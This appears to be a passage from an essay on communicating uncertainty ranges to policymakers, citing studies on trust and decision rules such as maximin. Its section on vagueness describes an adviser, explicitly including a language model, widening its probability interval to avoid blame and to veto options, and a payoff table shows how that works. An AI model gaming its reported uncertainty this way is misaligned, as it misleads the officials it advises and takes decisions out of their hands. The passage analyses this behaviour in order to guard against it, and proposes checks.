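The best estimate needs its own justification, such as a record of similar launches. Here the estimate favours launching, whereas the midpoint of the interval favours the pilot. Without such a justification, the overseer should leave the estimate out.

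Knowing why the range is wide lets the minister decide whether to wait for evidence, settle a dispute between experts, or accept that nobody knows. However, *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that researchers know much less about how people react to statements about the quality of evidence than about how they react to numerical ranges.

The evidence is mixed on whether giving a range makes officials look incompetent, as they often fear. A review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, reports that across several studies 25 to 49 per cent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took them as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups about breast screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust in the information, while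 more-educated women generally wanted to see the interval.

The way an adviser expresses uncertainty also matters. In experiments, people judged confident advisers more favourably than those who said they were "not sure". But they didn't dislike advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities, and they were more likely to choose an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. So the overseer can state a range confidently.

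People notice stated uncertainty. In the experiment reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, participants considered a number less certain when the text expressed uncertainty about it, whether in figures or in words. Whether people notice how much uncertainty there is is less clear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites research suggesting that very wide ranges may reduce trust, but also a study in which the public didn't react to changes in width.

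These findings concern ranges for statistics and risks, mostly from human sources. People may also trust a range without using it well. A minister may trust "5 to 30 per cent" and still plan as if the answer were 5. Giving her the thresholds for action makes that mistake harder, because she can see that the upper half of the range calls for a different action.

### Vagueness as a shield and as a veto

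If readers mostly ignore the width of intervals, an adviser can widen its own without much damage to its reputation. An adviser that reports a probability of harm between 0.01 and 0.90 can say afterwards that it warned of the danger, or that it never ruled out success. A language model could learn the same habit if its developers penalised confident mistakes more than useless answers. Scoring rules can't fully prevent this, because none is strictly proper for credal sets.

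Under a cautious rule, widening the interval also gives the adviser power over the decision. Suppose an honest assessment of the pension system would be 0.05 to 0.10, and the ministry uses maximin:

| Reported interval | Worst expected gain from launching | Worst expected gain from the pilot | Maximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 4.0 | 2.4 | Launch |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | −2.0 | 0.8 | Pilot |
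| 0.05 to 0.26 | −5.6 | −0.16 | Delay |

The adviser can block the launch, and then the pilot, by raising the upper limit. It only has to claim that a higher probability of harm is possible, not that harm is likely. This can also happen unintentionally. As Manchingal and colleagues note, intervals can only widen as a credal set takes in more models, so a ministry that keeps every opinion will tend to become more cautious.

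Permissive rules have the opposite problem. As the interval widens, they rule out fewer options, until almost anything is allowed and the decision falls to whoever chooses among the options that remain. DiGiovanni accepts that maximality permits a very wide variety of actions when beliefs are severely indeterminate, and thinks this is no reason to make the beliefs narrower. That may be right for a philosopher assessing beliefs, but an official could use the list of permitted options to justify a decision she had already made.

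The overseer can make both kinds of abuse harder by asking the model for its interval before telling it the payoffs, so it can't aim for a threshold. She should also require a specific reason for each endpoint. For an upper limit of 0.26, the model would have to describe the evidence that makes 0.26 credible and 0.20 too low. If it can't, the extra width shouldn't block the pilot.

She should also include the cost of delay, which the example set at zero, because the old system may be failing too. If delay costs 1 million euros, its worst expected result (−1) is lower than the pilot's (−0.8), so the pilot is the maximin choice even with the original interval of 0.05 to 0.30.
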